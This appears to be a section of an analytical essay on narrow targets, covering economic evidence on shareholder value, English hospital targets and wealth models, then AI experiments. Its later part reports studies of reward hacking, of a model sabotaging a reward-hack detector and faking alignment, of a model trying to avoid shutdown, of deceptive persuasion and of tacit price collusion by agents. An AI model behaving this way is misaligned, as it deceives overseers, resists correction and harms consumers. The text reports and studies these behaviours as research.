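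Like the collapses, these recoveries have no comparison case, and good ocean conditions may have helped some of them. Still, the growth of dozens of stocks after managers reduced fishing is stronger evidence than any one collapse. Cod stocks off New England remain depleted under the same law.

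## Economic evidence: company targets, public services and inequality

Most of the forests and fisheries in the previous section had no similar, untouched counterpart for comparison. Economists can sometimes find better comparisons, because thousands of firms change their managers in different years, and neighbouring countries sometimes set different targets for the same public service.

### From full employment to shareholder value

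Tim O'Reilly, the founder of a computer-book publisher, applies the argument about narrow targets to whole economies. In *Our Skynet Moment*, a chapter of his 2017 book *WTF?*, he compares the market to Skynet, the computer system that turns on its makers in the *Terminator* films. He describes people and trading programs as the market's parts, and says its objective function, which he calls a "fitness function", has changed twice since the Second World War.

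| Objective | The history | The causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full employment, from the 1940s | Governments came to see mass unemployment as a threat to capitalism | Scarce workers won higher wages, firms raised prices, and inflation took off |
| Low inflation, from the 1970s | The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, restricted the supply of money | Inflation fell, at the cost of high unemployment |
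| Shareholder value, from about 1980 | Companies paid executives in shares, and business schools taught that a manager's duty was to the owners | Firms held down wages and investment, and inequality widened |

The history is broadly right but simplified. Oil prices also drove inflation in the 1970s, and since 1977 US law has required the Federal Reserve to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices. Shareholder value is also a different kind of objective, because company boards adopted it rather than governments.

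The evidence that pursuing low inflation raised unemployment is fairly strong. US inflation fell from more than 13 per cent in 1980 to about 3 per cent in 1983, so the policy met its narrow target, but unemployment rose to nearly 11 per cent. Most economists had expected this heavy side effect.

The claim about shareholder value needs more support. O'Reilly begins with Milton Friedman, the economist who argued in 1970 that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits. Friedman wanted shareholders to choose their own good causes instead of having managers choose for them. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling warned that managers may serve themselves at the owners' expense, and others concluded that companies should pay managers mostly in shares. An executive paid this way gains from a lower wage bill, because it raises profits and the share price. An executive who resists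 lowering it may be fired. In a 2023 article listed in his archive *AI, Algorithms, Antitrust, and the Economy*, O'Reilly adds that we cannot expect executives to restrain a company when they share its "reward function".

His evidence is mostly two trends that coincide. Wages fell from nearly 54 per cent of US GDP in 1970 to 44 per cent in 2013, while company profits rose from about 4 per cent to nearly 11 per cent. Between 2004 and 2013 large American companies spent 51 per cent of their profits on buying back their own shares and 35 per cent on dividends, which left 14 per cent to reinvest.

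Both figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Wages exclude employers' payments for health insurance, which grew a great deal over the period. Companies also deduct most research and training costs before they calculate profit, so the 14 per cent leaves out most of that spending. Laura Tyson, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, also cautioned O'Reilly that small businesses, not large public companies, provide most jobs. O'Reilly replies that the ideal of maximising profit has spread from the stock market to the rest of society, but he offers little evidence for this further causal claim.

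### When a business graduate takes over

A proper test would compare firms that adopted shareholder value with similar firms that did not. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) come close in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*. They follow firms that appointed their first chief executive with a business degree, and compare them with firms of similar size in the same industry and region whose chief executives never had one. They also check that the two groups were following similar trends before the appointment.

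| Five years after the appointment, relative to comparison firms | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that made the switch | 1,300 | 2,366 |
| Earnings per worker | 6.2% lower | 2.6% lower |
| Labour share | 5 points lower | 3.4 points lower |
| Annual profit as a share of assets | about 1.6 points higher | about 1.5 points higher |
| Output, employment, investment, productivity | no clear change | no clear change |

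The *labour share* is the part of the value a firm adds that goes to its workers. Earnings mostly grew more slowly than at comparison firms, and pay cuts were not typical.

Business graduates did not make firms more productive, so money simply moved from workers to shareholders. A productivity gain would have supported the most obvious defence of lower pay, which is that it might have led to growth that later benefited everyone. In the terms of the budget model, wages and profits drew on the same resource, and managers who aimed at profits left less for wages.

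A firm might choose a business graduate because it already plans to hold down pay. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked separately at 290 Danish cases in which the previous manager had retired or died, and found that earnings were 3 per cent lower and the labour share 3.8 points lower under business graduates. In the United States, they used the fact that boards with more business graduates tend to appoint another as chief executive when the previous one retires. Wages at firms with such boards had not lagged before the retirement but fell behind afterwards. Replacing one non-business manager with another had no such effect, nor did appointing a Danish manager with an economics degree.

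When foreign demand for a Danish firm's products rose, non-business managers shared some of the gain with workers. Wages rose by about 1.7 per cent for every 10 per cent increase in value added per worker. Under business managers, wages did not respond. Neither group cut wages when foreign demand fell.

Two findings link this behaviour specifically to shareholder value. After the switch, American firms' annual reports emphasised shareholder value and cost-cutting more. In Denmark, managers who graduated after 1980, when business schools taught the doctrine more widely, reduced the labour share by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for earlier graduates.

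This is good evidence that a manager's training affects wages, but weaker evidence that the objective itself does, since a business degree teaches many things and may attract people who already care less about sharing profits. To address this selection problem, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022), an earlier version of the paper, studied Danes whose role models had influenced their choice of degree, and concluded that the education was responsible. The 2025 version leaves the question to a companion paper. The American result for the labour share is less secure than the one for earnings, because Acemoglu and colleagues cannot rule out that the fall continued an earlier decline.

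They estimate that the change in managers would explain about 20 per cent of the fall in the American labour share. The share of employees at American public companies who worked under business graduates rose by about 20 percentage points. A fifth of the 5-point effect is 1 point, and the national labour share fell by about 5 points. The same calculation gives 7 per cent for Denmark. The American figure assumes that private firms, for which the study has no data on managers' education, changed in the same way.

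The estimate for wages, also about 20 per cent of the slowdown since 1980, needs the much bolder assumption that pay growth stays 1.7 percentage points a year lower for as long as the business manager remains. After 20 years a worker would earn almost 30 per cent less than a counterpart elsewhere, which is hard to believe unless the better workers can't leave. The study follows firms for only five years.

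### Other causes of inequality

A full explanation of the labour share would not account for all inequality. The labour share measures how income is split between workers and owners, whereas much of the growth in American inequality has been between workers, for example between graduates and everyone else. Acemoglu and colleagues found somewhat larger losses among lower-paid workers, so business managers may have contributed to both kinds of inequality, but the study did not estimate their effect on overall income inequality.

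In slides for a 2023 talk, Acemoglu and colleagues listed the causes that economists have usually studied: technology, trade, the growth of very large firms, the falling value of the minimum wage, weaker unions and the threat of moving jobs abroad. The largest single estimate is for automation, to which research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attributes 52 per cent of the growth in US income inequality between 1980 and 2016 (Dizikes, 2026, *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*). This figure cannot be added to the 20 per cent for business managers, because the two measure different quantities.

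Automation is also partly linked to the company's objective. According to Dizikes, firms often automated jobs in which workers earned more than similar people elsewhere. Doing so can raise profits with little gain in output, and Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this choice of jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of automation's productivity gains. A firm that aimed at output would have had less reason to choose those jobs. However, Danish firms did not buy more robots after appointing business managers, so the two causes do not appear to be the same.

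O'Reilly is therefore probably right that the pursuit of shareholder value held down some people's wages, but the evidence does not support his stronger claim that it is the "master algorithm" behind inequality in general.

### Paying for the part that employers can measure

Share-based pay rewards one result of an executive's work. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the *multitask model*, which describes what happens when an employer rewards one task in a job that contains several.

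In the simplest version, a worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. The worker finds some satisfaction in the job and would put reasonable effort into both for a fixed salary. A bonus on the measured task increases effort there. If both tasks use the same hours or concentration, this extra effort makes it harder to put effort into the other task, so the worker does less of it.

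Suppose a surgeon puts effort *x* into treating more patients and *y* into the care each one receives, and the benefit to patients is *x* × *y*. The surgeon's cost of effort is (*x*² + *y*²)/2 + *kxy* − *m*(*x* + *y*), where *k* measures how strongly the two tasks compete and *m* is the satisfaction from each unit of effort. In each column below, *m* is set so that the surgeon chooses *x* = *y* = 4 without a bonus. The hospital then pays a bonus of *b* for each unit of *x*, and the surgeon chooses the *x* and *y* that maximise the bonus minus the cost of effort.

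| Bonus, *b* | Tasks compete (*k* = 0.5) | Tasks are independent (*k* = 0) | Tasks help each other (*k* = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 × 3 = 18 | 5.5 × 4 = 22 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| 3 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 7 × 4 = 28 | 8 × 6 = 48 |
| 6 | 12 × 0 = 0 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 12 × 8 = 96 |

The target is equally narrow in all three columns, but the bonus's effect depends on how the tasks interact. When they compete, a modest bonus still helps patients, a bonus of 3 leaves them where they started, and a bonus of 6 leaves them with no care. When the tasks help each other, as they would if a surgeon became more skilful with practice, the same bonus improves results that nobody measured.

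Holmström and Milgrom used the model to explain why so many people earn a plain salary even though their employers could measure part of their work. If the unmeasured task matters enough and competes strongly with the measured one for the worker's effort, a weak bonus or none may be best. An employer can also give the two tasks to different people, so that a strong bonus for one task cannot draw effort from the other. Schools deciding whether to pay teachers by test results face this choice, because test scores do not measure pupils' curiosity.

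### Waiting times in English hospitals

England tried strong rewards and penalties on a national scale. In the late 1990s, many National Health Service (NHS) patients waited more than a year for an operation. From 2001, the government set maximum waiting times, published a rating of up to three stars for each hospital, and dismissed some chief executives whose hospitals did badly.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning. They argue that such a system assumes that the part the government measures can stand for the whole, and that gaming does not matter. They describe cases where these assumptions failed. Some ambulance services altered their records so that slow responses appeared to meet an eight-minute target. Some patients waited in ambulances outside emergency departments, because the clock on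 a four-hour target started only when they went in. At one eye hospital, staff met the target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

The eye hospital is an example of the multitask model, since new and returning patients compete for the same doctors, whereas the falsified ambulance records are an example of Goodhart's law.

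In a companion article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood explain why the public can learn so little from a met target. The reported result is the same whether all is well, the hospital neglected what nobody measured, staff followed the letter of the target but defeated its purpose, or staff falsified the figures.

Comparing England with a country that had no such regime can help to separate them. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) used Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not penalise hospitals as England did. Waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland. The paper also compared English hospitals under more and less pressure from the targets, and found no sign that they had diverted effort from less closely monitored work. Patients did not leave hospital in worse health. *Naming & Shaming*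 (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales, where the main difference after 2001 was what happened to hospitals that missed their targets. It also found that the English regime shortened waits. This finding is compatible with the study of gaming, which Gwyn Bevan also worked on.

One reason is that they show different things. Audits and complaints can reveal serious harm at a particular hospital, but not whether it was typical. A comparison of averages can show that most patients waited less without serious harm elsewhere, but miss harm to 25 people at one eye hospital. It can detect diverted effort only where somebody kept records, and the regime's critics were most worried about unrecorded work.

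Rising budgets probably helped too. NHS spending was growing by more than 5 per cent a year after inflation, so hospitals could shorten waits without cutting as much elsewhere. Scotland's spending also rose, so money alone does not explain the difference in waits. But hospitals with a fixed budget might have met the same targets by cutting other patients' care.

The four-hour limit in emergency departments distorted doctors' decisions but still benefited patients. Club Troppo's blog post *When big brother knows best* (2018) quotes the abstract of a study of the limit's effects. Affected patients waited 19 minutes less, and deaths among them fell by 14 per cent. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment and admitted more people to hospital wards, which is expensive and not always necessary. The study compared patients by severity and hospitals by how crowded they were, and found evidence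 that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, had saved lives. The target helped patients despite the side effect of extra admissions because the time they spent waiting itself affected the outcome people wanted.

### Prosperity, equality and the environment

Hospitals had a few targets, but a national government has many, and Schmachtenberger's general thesis is that success on one measure of progress often costs something outside it. Wu, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Bottom Line or Trilemma?*, asked whether any country had achieved prosperity, equality and a low environmental impact together. They used one indicator and one threshold for each:

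- *Prosperity*: national income of at least $12,746 a person a year, the World Bank's line for a high-income country in 2017.
- *Equality*: a Gini coefficient for income below 0.30. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it.
- *Environment*: an ecological footprint of no more than 1.68 global hectares a person. The footprint converts the use of crops, timber, fish and so on, and the land needed to absorb carbon dioxide, into an area of average land. If everyone used 1.68 hectares, humanity would use about as much as the planet renews.

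They followed 59 countries from 1995 to 2017 and took averages over the period for a larger group of 140.

| Thresholds met together | Countries |
|---|---|
| Prosperity and equality | A few |
| Equality and environment | A few |
| Prosperity and environment | None |
| All three | None |

Because the third row is empty, the fourth must be empty too. Wu and colleagues conclude that the results strongly suggest a worldwide trilemma and recommend that rich countries put redistribution and care for the environment ahead of further growth.

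The data do not establish causes, because correlations between countries can also arise from something that affects both quantities, such as climate, natural resources or a country's place in world trade. The study also does not test the pursuit of a single target, since no government in the sample maximised only income. Rich countries have large footprints partly because they burn fossil fuels, and carbon makes up more than half of humanity's total footprint. A country that became rich on clean electricity might have a smaller footprint, but few have yet had the chance.

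Equality further complicates the recommendation, because countries with *less* inequality tended to have larger footprints in these data. By contrast, the Beijer Institute's *The sustainability trilemma* (2024), a summary by one of the institutes involved, says that concentrated wealth often leads to more consumption and environmental damage. Wu and colleagues think the likely reason for the study's result is that poorer people spend more of any extra income, so redistribution can raise total consumption. Redistribution may be right on other grounds, but the study gives no reason to expect it to shrink a country's footprint.

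The data also have weaknesses. Inequality figures were missing for at least half of the world's countries in any given year, and the researchers filled some gaps in the 59-country sample by drawing a straight line between the years they had. The paper names Belgium and New Zealand among the few countries that improved on all three measures, but elsewhere describes New Zealand as drifting towards greater inequality.

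Still, the study is evidence that adding goals is not enough when those goals compete for the same land and fuel. Governments have endorsed all three aims for decades, and the United Nations included them in its Sustainable Development Goals in 2015.

### Inequality without a target

O'Reilly and Schmachtenberger both attribute inequality to the goals people pursue, but the *yard-sale model* produces extreme inequality even though nobody in it pursues a goal. The physicist Anirban Chakraborti described the model in 2002. It is named after yard sales, where people trade second-hand goods and sometimes pay too much or too little.

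A group of people start with equal wealth. At each step, two of them, picked at random, toss a fair coin for a fixed fraction of the poorer person's wealth. Each bet has an expected gain of zero for both people, but if the group continues for long enough, one person ends up with almost all the wealth.

The typical person becomes poorer because a gain and a loss of the same percentage do not cancel out. Suppose each stake is 20 per cent of the poorer person's wealth, and someone with 100 always meets richer people. A win takes them to 120, and a loss then takes 24, which leaves 96. Losing first and then winning also leaves 96. After 50 wins and 50 losses, they have about 13 left. The average over all possible sequences is still 100, because a few very lucky people win far more than half their bets.

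This cannot stop halfway. Each person's expected wealth after the next bet equals their current wealth, which can never fall below zero or rise above the total. By the martingale convergence theorem in probability, any quantity with these properties eventually settles down. Wealth cannot settle while people are still betting noticeable amounts, so the stakes must shrink towards zero. Because the stake depends on the poorer person in each pair, every pair must eventually contain someone with practically nothing, so at most one person can have anything left. Everyone who starts is equally likely to be that person.

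The model shows that inequality can emerge without an objective function, so the no-target explanation is possible, but it does not show that real inequality arose this way. In real trade both sides usually gain, most people live on wages rather than bets, and few would risk a fifth of their wealth on a coin toss. The result also depends on how the stake is set. In a version by the physicists Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko, people bet a small fixed sum and stop when they have nothing. Wealth then settles into a stable distribution with a Gini coefficient of 0.5, which is unequal but far from one person owning everything.

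Real markets have two features that the model leaves out. People and firms try to win, and the rich get better advice and cheaper loans and can take more risk, which should concentrate wealth faster. Governments also redistribute wealth through taxes, pensions and free schooling. Bruce Boghosian, a mathematician at Tufts University, and his colleagues have added both features to the model. A flat tax on wealth, shared out equally, prevents the collapse as long as the advantage of the rich is not too large. With a 20 per cent stake, average wealth of 100 and a 1 per cent wealth tax at each bet, someone who always meets richer people receives 1 from the tax each time. Their wealth typically stops falling at around 33 instead of heading for zero. If the advantage of the rich outweighs the tax, part of the total wealth again collects in very few hands.

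The extended model closely fits data on American wealth, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model with several adjustable parameters can match one smooth curve even if its assumptions are wrong. A better test would be whether it predicts how the distribution of wealth changes after a country alters its taxes.

O'Reilly wrote in 2020 that attempts to restrain the big technology companies will fail "unless we change the objective function of our economic algorithms". But if chance and compounding also concentrate wealth, an economy in which no company maximised its share price could still become very unequal, and reducing that inequality would still require taxes or some other way to redistribute wealth.

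## Experiments with AI systems trained on one target

Researchers can train two copies of an AI system differently and compare them, whereas nobody can rerun English hospitals from 2001 under different targets. Such experiments can therefore separate causes that case histories cannot. How much the results show about the general argument depends on what AI systems have in common with forests and economies.

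### Neural networks as complex systems

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training process sets. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2023 that neural networks, like traffic, markets and ecosystems, are *complex adaptive systems*, meaning complex systems whose parts adapt to their surroundings and to each other. Simple attempts to control such systems often fail to have the intended effect. A city that builds roads to relieve congestion, for example, may attract enough new drivers to make it worse.

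He gives two reasons to expect similar trouble with networks. Enlarging a network can produce abilities that nobody planned, and its parts influence one another through feedback, so engineers often cannot trace a failure to one component. Some standard engineering remedies also don't carry over to networks. For example, duplicate parts make an aircraft safer, but when a network learns several copies of the same function, researchers have more trouble working out what any of them does.

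Steinhardt also has doubts about the analogy, because drivers, firms and bacteria all adapt independently, whereas a single artificial neuron does not. He replies that groups of neurons might start to behave like small agents, and that a network in use is part of a larger system of people and other software, which do adapt. The second reply is stronger, since the first relies on a comparison with compulsions in the human brain. He conceded at the time that networks did not yet commonly resist change or develop their own goals.

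One reader objected that the argument is partly circular, because if "complex" means hard to understand, then of course complex systems are hard to control. The same reader pointed out that most of the examples describe a single attempt, whereas a city whose new road fills up can learn from that and try a congestion charge next. The second objection is particularly strong for AI, because a developer can often retrain a system within weeks, while German foresters waited a century to see their results. However, repeated attempts correct only the faults that somebody measures.

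### Early experiments with scores

In *reinforcement learning*, an AI system attempts a task many times, and a person or a program scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that whatever the system did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely.

Early experiments on side effects used tiny simulated worlds. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained agents to reach a goal on a grid quickly. The shortest route pushed a box permanently into a corner, and the agents took that route because their score ignored the box. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied language models, the networks that generate text. They used one large *reward model*, a network that rates answers, to stand in for human judgement, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against a small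 reward model, the small model's rating kept rising while the large model's rating rose and then fell. For a method that picks the best of many answers, the gain in the large model's rating followed the formula *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* measures how far the answers have moved from the original language model's and *α* and *β* are constants. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

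Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that systems trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, also improve and then get worse. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues combined several reward models. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. These results are examples of Goodhart's law. Several newer experiments also measure harms that the score doesn't capture.

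### Tasks that need balance

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models would pursue one quantity at the expense of another. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. The experiment involved no training. At each step the model read the state of a simulation and its latest rewards, then replied with one or two numbers.

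Both models could usually keep one quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature, but they often failed when they had to manage two independent quantities at once. In one run, GPT-4o mini had pushed the second quantity 287 units above its target by step 28. It then consumed 10 more units and, with a few interruptions, kept raising the amount to 15, 20, 25 and so on. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, and the quantity was almost 11,000 units above target.

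In another task, the models had 10 units a step to divide between two goals, and each unit added less benefit the more its goal had already received. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with fairly even splits but gave everything to the first goal from step 11 onwards, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. Performance improved notably when the instructions added that balance was beneficial, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

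Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to a runaway optimiser, a machine that maximises one quantity without limit. But the rewards in these tasks covered both goals and penalised harmful excess, so a system that maximised its reward would have kept the balance. If, for illustration, each total were worth its square root, Claude's totals would be worth 45.2, while an even split of the same units would be worth 49.6. A single or incomplete target therefore doesn't explain why the models failed to optimise the score they had.

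The researchers offer *self-imitation* as one explanation, and it fits the published runs well. A language model continues patterns in text, and its own earlier replies are part of the text it reads. In the run that ended at 125 and 1,105, GPT-4o mini divided its units 5–5, 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, then repeated 0–10 to the end. This looks more like continuing a number series than pursuing a goal. The researchers also suggest that training by reward leaves models with a general tendency to seek more of everything. This experiment can't test that because it didn't compare models with different training.

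The paper gives examples of failures but doesn't count them, and some runs succeeded throughout. The instructions told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have encouraged them to seek more. The paper describes the models as neglecting the second quantity, but *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same work, says only that this happened "sometimes". In the paper's excerpts from three failed GPT-4o mini runs, the other quantity stays within 12 units of its target.

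Newer models may do better. *EcoGym* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on simulated businesses that ran for up to a year. In a freelancing task, one agent settled into a regular cycle of inspecting jobs, submitting work and restoring its energy. However, this was a different task, and results varied considerably between runs.

Tests with a shared resource also suggest that ability matters. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated an experiment in which several copies of a model share a fishery for 12 months. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the stock alive. GPT-4o mini and all the Llama and Qwen models destroyed it, typically within two months, after taking more than 70 per cent of the fish in the first harvest. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of people kept a shared supply of apples going for 1,000 steps,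 while groups of language-model agents used theirs up before step 250, even though their apples grew back faster.

### Cheating on coding tests

In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. In it, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues examined what else changes when a model learns *reward hacking* during training, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

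Researchers began with a model that had learned only to predict text, and trained it further on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick is to make the program stop early and report success before any test has run. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing tasks on which these tricks worked. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

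At about the point where cheating became common, the model also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks, in ways its training had never rewarded. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. When they asked about its goals, in about half of its responses its private reasoning involved pretending to share its developers' aims.

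MacDiarmid and colleagues found three effective remedies:

- They stopped the model from cheating in the first place.
- They widened the range of situations in its safety training.
- They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which they call *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of tasks, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

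The third remedy is the most informative because it didn't change the score. The tests still didn't measure whether the code worked properly, and the model still exploited that gap. The incomplete target therefore explains the cheating, but it doesn't explain the sabotage by itself. According to the researchers, the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other kinds of dishonesty. If the instructions allow the trick, using it no longer counts as dishonest, so it is less likely to lead to sabotage.

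The second remedy, ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, bears on the objection to Steinhardt. After this training, the model behaved well in chats but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, carrying out longer tasks with software tools. The training corrected the behaviour it covered, so developers who tested only conversations would have concluded that they had fixed the problem. But once the researchers knew about the remaining fault, they could correct it with broader training, so repeated attempts did help.

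The researchers made the initial cheating much more likely by supplying the tricks and picking vulnerable tasks. They got similar results when they described the tricks in the instructions instead of in training documents. But they did not teach the sabotage, so their choices explain it less well than they explain the cheating.

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by a separate group, had reported a related effect a few months earlier. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained several models to copy about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a poem with the words a grader was looking for. One of the models, GPT-4.1, then gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down. Models trained on honest answers to the same tasks did not. The study supports the idea that cheating can spread into other misconduct, but it doesn't repeat Anthropic's experiment, because these models learned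 by copying examples rather than through reinforcement learning.

### Winning an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that learn to please an audience. They had two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

El and Zou had a model write two versions of each message, with instructions to remain truthful. GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people, each with a different biography, who chose between the versions. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the versions the majority had preferred. A second method, *text feedback*, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o checked the results for falsehoods and other harmful content, and human checkers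 agreed with it in 88 of 100 sampled cases.

With text feedback, the trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.5 to 57.5 per cent of contests, where 50 per cent would be a tie. The table shows how often GPT-4o flagged their messages. The last two columns give the average relative change across both models and both training methods, first for the audience El and Zou described with biographies, then for the one they described only by age, income and similar facts.

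| Behaviour | Qwen, before and after text feedback | Llama, before and after text feedback | Average change, biographies | Average change, demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Populism in campaigns | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
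| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +22% | −6% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +71% | +9% |

Most of the harmful behaviours became more common with the first audience, but many of the absolute changes were small. Qwen, for example, misrepresented about 4 more products in every 1,000. Its disinformation on social media nearly tripled, while Llama's fell. Only misrepresentation and populism increased consistently with both audiences.

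The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3 per cent gain in sales and a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, appear together in its summary but come from different training methods, so they do not describe a single trade-off. Under the first method, Llama's sales rose by 6.3 points and its misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. Qwen misrepresented products more often under both methods, though its sales hardly rose under either.

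El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change may come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of which version the audience picked. During training, each model's drafts also competed only with each other. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a score omits truth, but it does not test whether an honest firm would lose customers to a dishonest one, which the argument about competition depends on.

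The audience could not check what it read, which favoured made-up claims. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description mentioned no material. A real buyer could return the product and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication. They also tested sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, but these people judged only the pitches and did not buy the products.

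### High prices without an agreement

The buyers in that experiment had no protection against false claims, but buyers are normally protected against high prices because another seller can charge less. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether this protection still works when language models set the prices.

In a simulated market, two sellers of similar products each had an agent running on GPT-4 that set their prices for 300 periods. The agents could see both sellers' past prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves, but could not communicate with each other. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate.

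If a product costs 1 to make, the demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price while the other keeps its price the same. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93, and each firm would earn roughly 50 per cent more than under competition.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first repeated that profit was the priority, while the second mentioned that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets, but they were much higher under the first, where total profits came close to the monopoly level and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. Agents given the first set also knew that lower prices sell more, as they said when asked, so the difference in emphasis was enough to change the prices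 they set.

To find out why, the researchers returned to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by an average of 0.039, about 5 per cent of a monopolist's mark-up. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by 0.038. Both replacements erased the agent's original notes, but they moved the price in opposite directions, so the content of the new sentence must have mattered.

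When firms keep prices high without an agreement, economists usually explain it by saying that each firm expects rivals to punish a price cut by starting a price war. The agents did respond to price cuts in this way, but only weakly. Under the first instructions, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other typically cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period. A rival would have little to fear from that response, so the agents' caution about price wars may have mattered more than any punishment they carried out.

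Fish and colleagues report that the main results hold with the much newer GPT-5.2 and when the two firms differ in demand or use different pricing algorithms. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found a related effect, in which agents choosing quantities of several goods for their firms divided the market between them.

High prices are not inevitable, however. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found high prices when two identical agents both gave weight to future profits. Differences between the agents mostly weakened the effect, except when a larger model faced a smaller one, because the larger could set a high price and the smaller would follow. An instruction against collusion brought prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost and below the usual competitive level.

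These effects are emergent in the strict sense, because nobody designed either agent to collude and the high price depends on how the two respond to each other. The profit target is incomplete because it ignores buyers, but the same target does them little harm when the other seller competes. The markets were also unusually favourable to high prices, with few sellers and no newcomers. Pairs of people often keep prices or profits high in laboratory markets too. Fish and colleagues did not include human sellers, so their experiment can't show that AI makes the problem worse.

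### Habits or maximisers

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained on a score will not necessarily try to maximise that score. Many arguments about the dangers of a single target depend on the assumption that it will. Turner described reward as a signal that strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and said the system need not have reward as a goal or even represent it.

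Suppose a trainer rewards a cleaning robot whenever a camera shows an empty floor. If the robot earns its rewards by picking up rubbish, training strengthens that habit. Covering the lens with a picture of an empty floor would earn the same reward, but the robot won't learn to do this if it never tries it during training. After training, it may keep picking up rubbish even where it could easily cheat.

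Turner's account fits the balance tasks well, because the models repeated a pattern even when the immediate rewards favoured something else. It also fits Anthropic's study. The model earned its rewards by the same tricks with and without inoculation, but it misbehaved far less elsewhere when its instructions had allowed those tricks. A theory based only on the score can't explain that difference. Turner later worked on a more direct test with Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They asked a model to solve tasks under instructions that encouraged cheating, discarded every answer that cheated, and trained the model on the honest answers without those instructions. The model then cheated more than before, apparently because some of the reasoning behind the honest answers still considered cheating.

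The objection is much weaker against the results on over-optimised reward models. Choosing the highest-rated of a thousand answers can select a bad one if the rating is faulty, even if the model that wrote them has no goal, because the selection does the optimising. Similarly, if false claims win more often in El and Zou's experiment, training on the winning messages makes false claims more common, whether or not the model is trying to sell anything. The third premise of the general argument requires a process that searches hard for a higher score, and training can be that process.

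The objection also does not apply to the pricing agents, which pursued profit because they were instructed to. A language model can adopt a goal from a sentence in its prompt, regardless of how it was trained.

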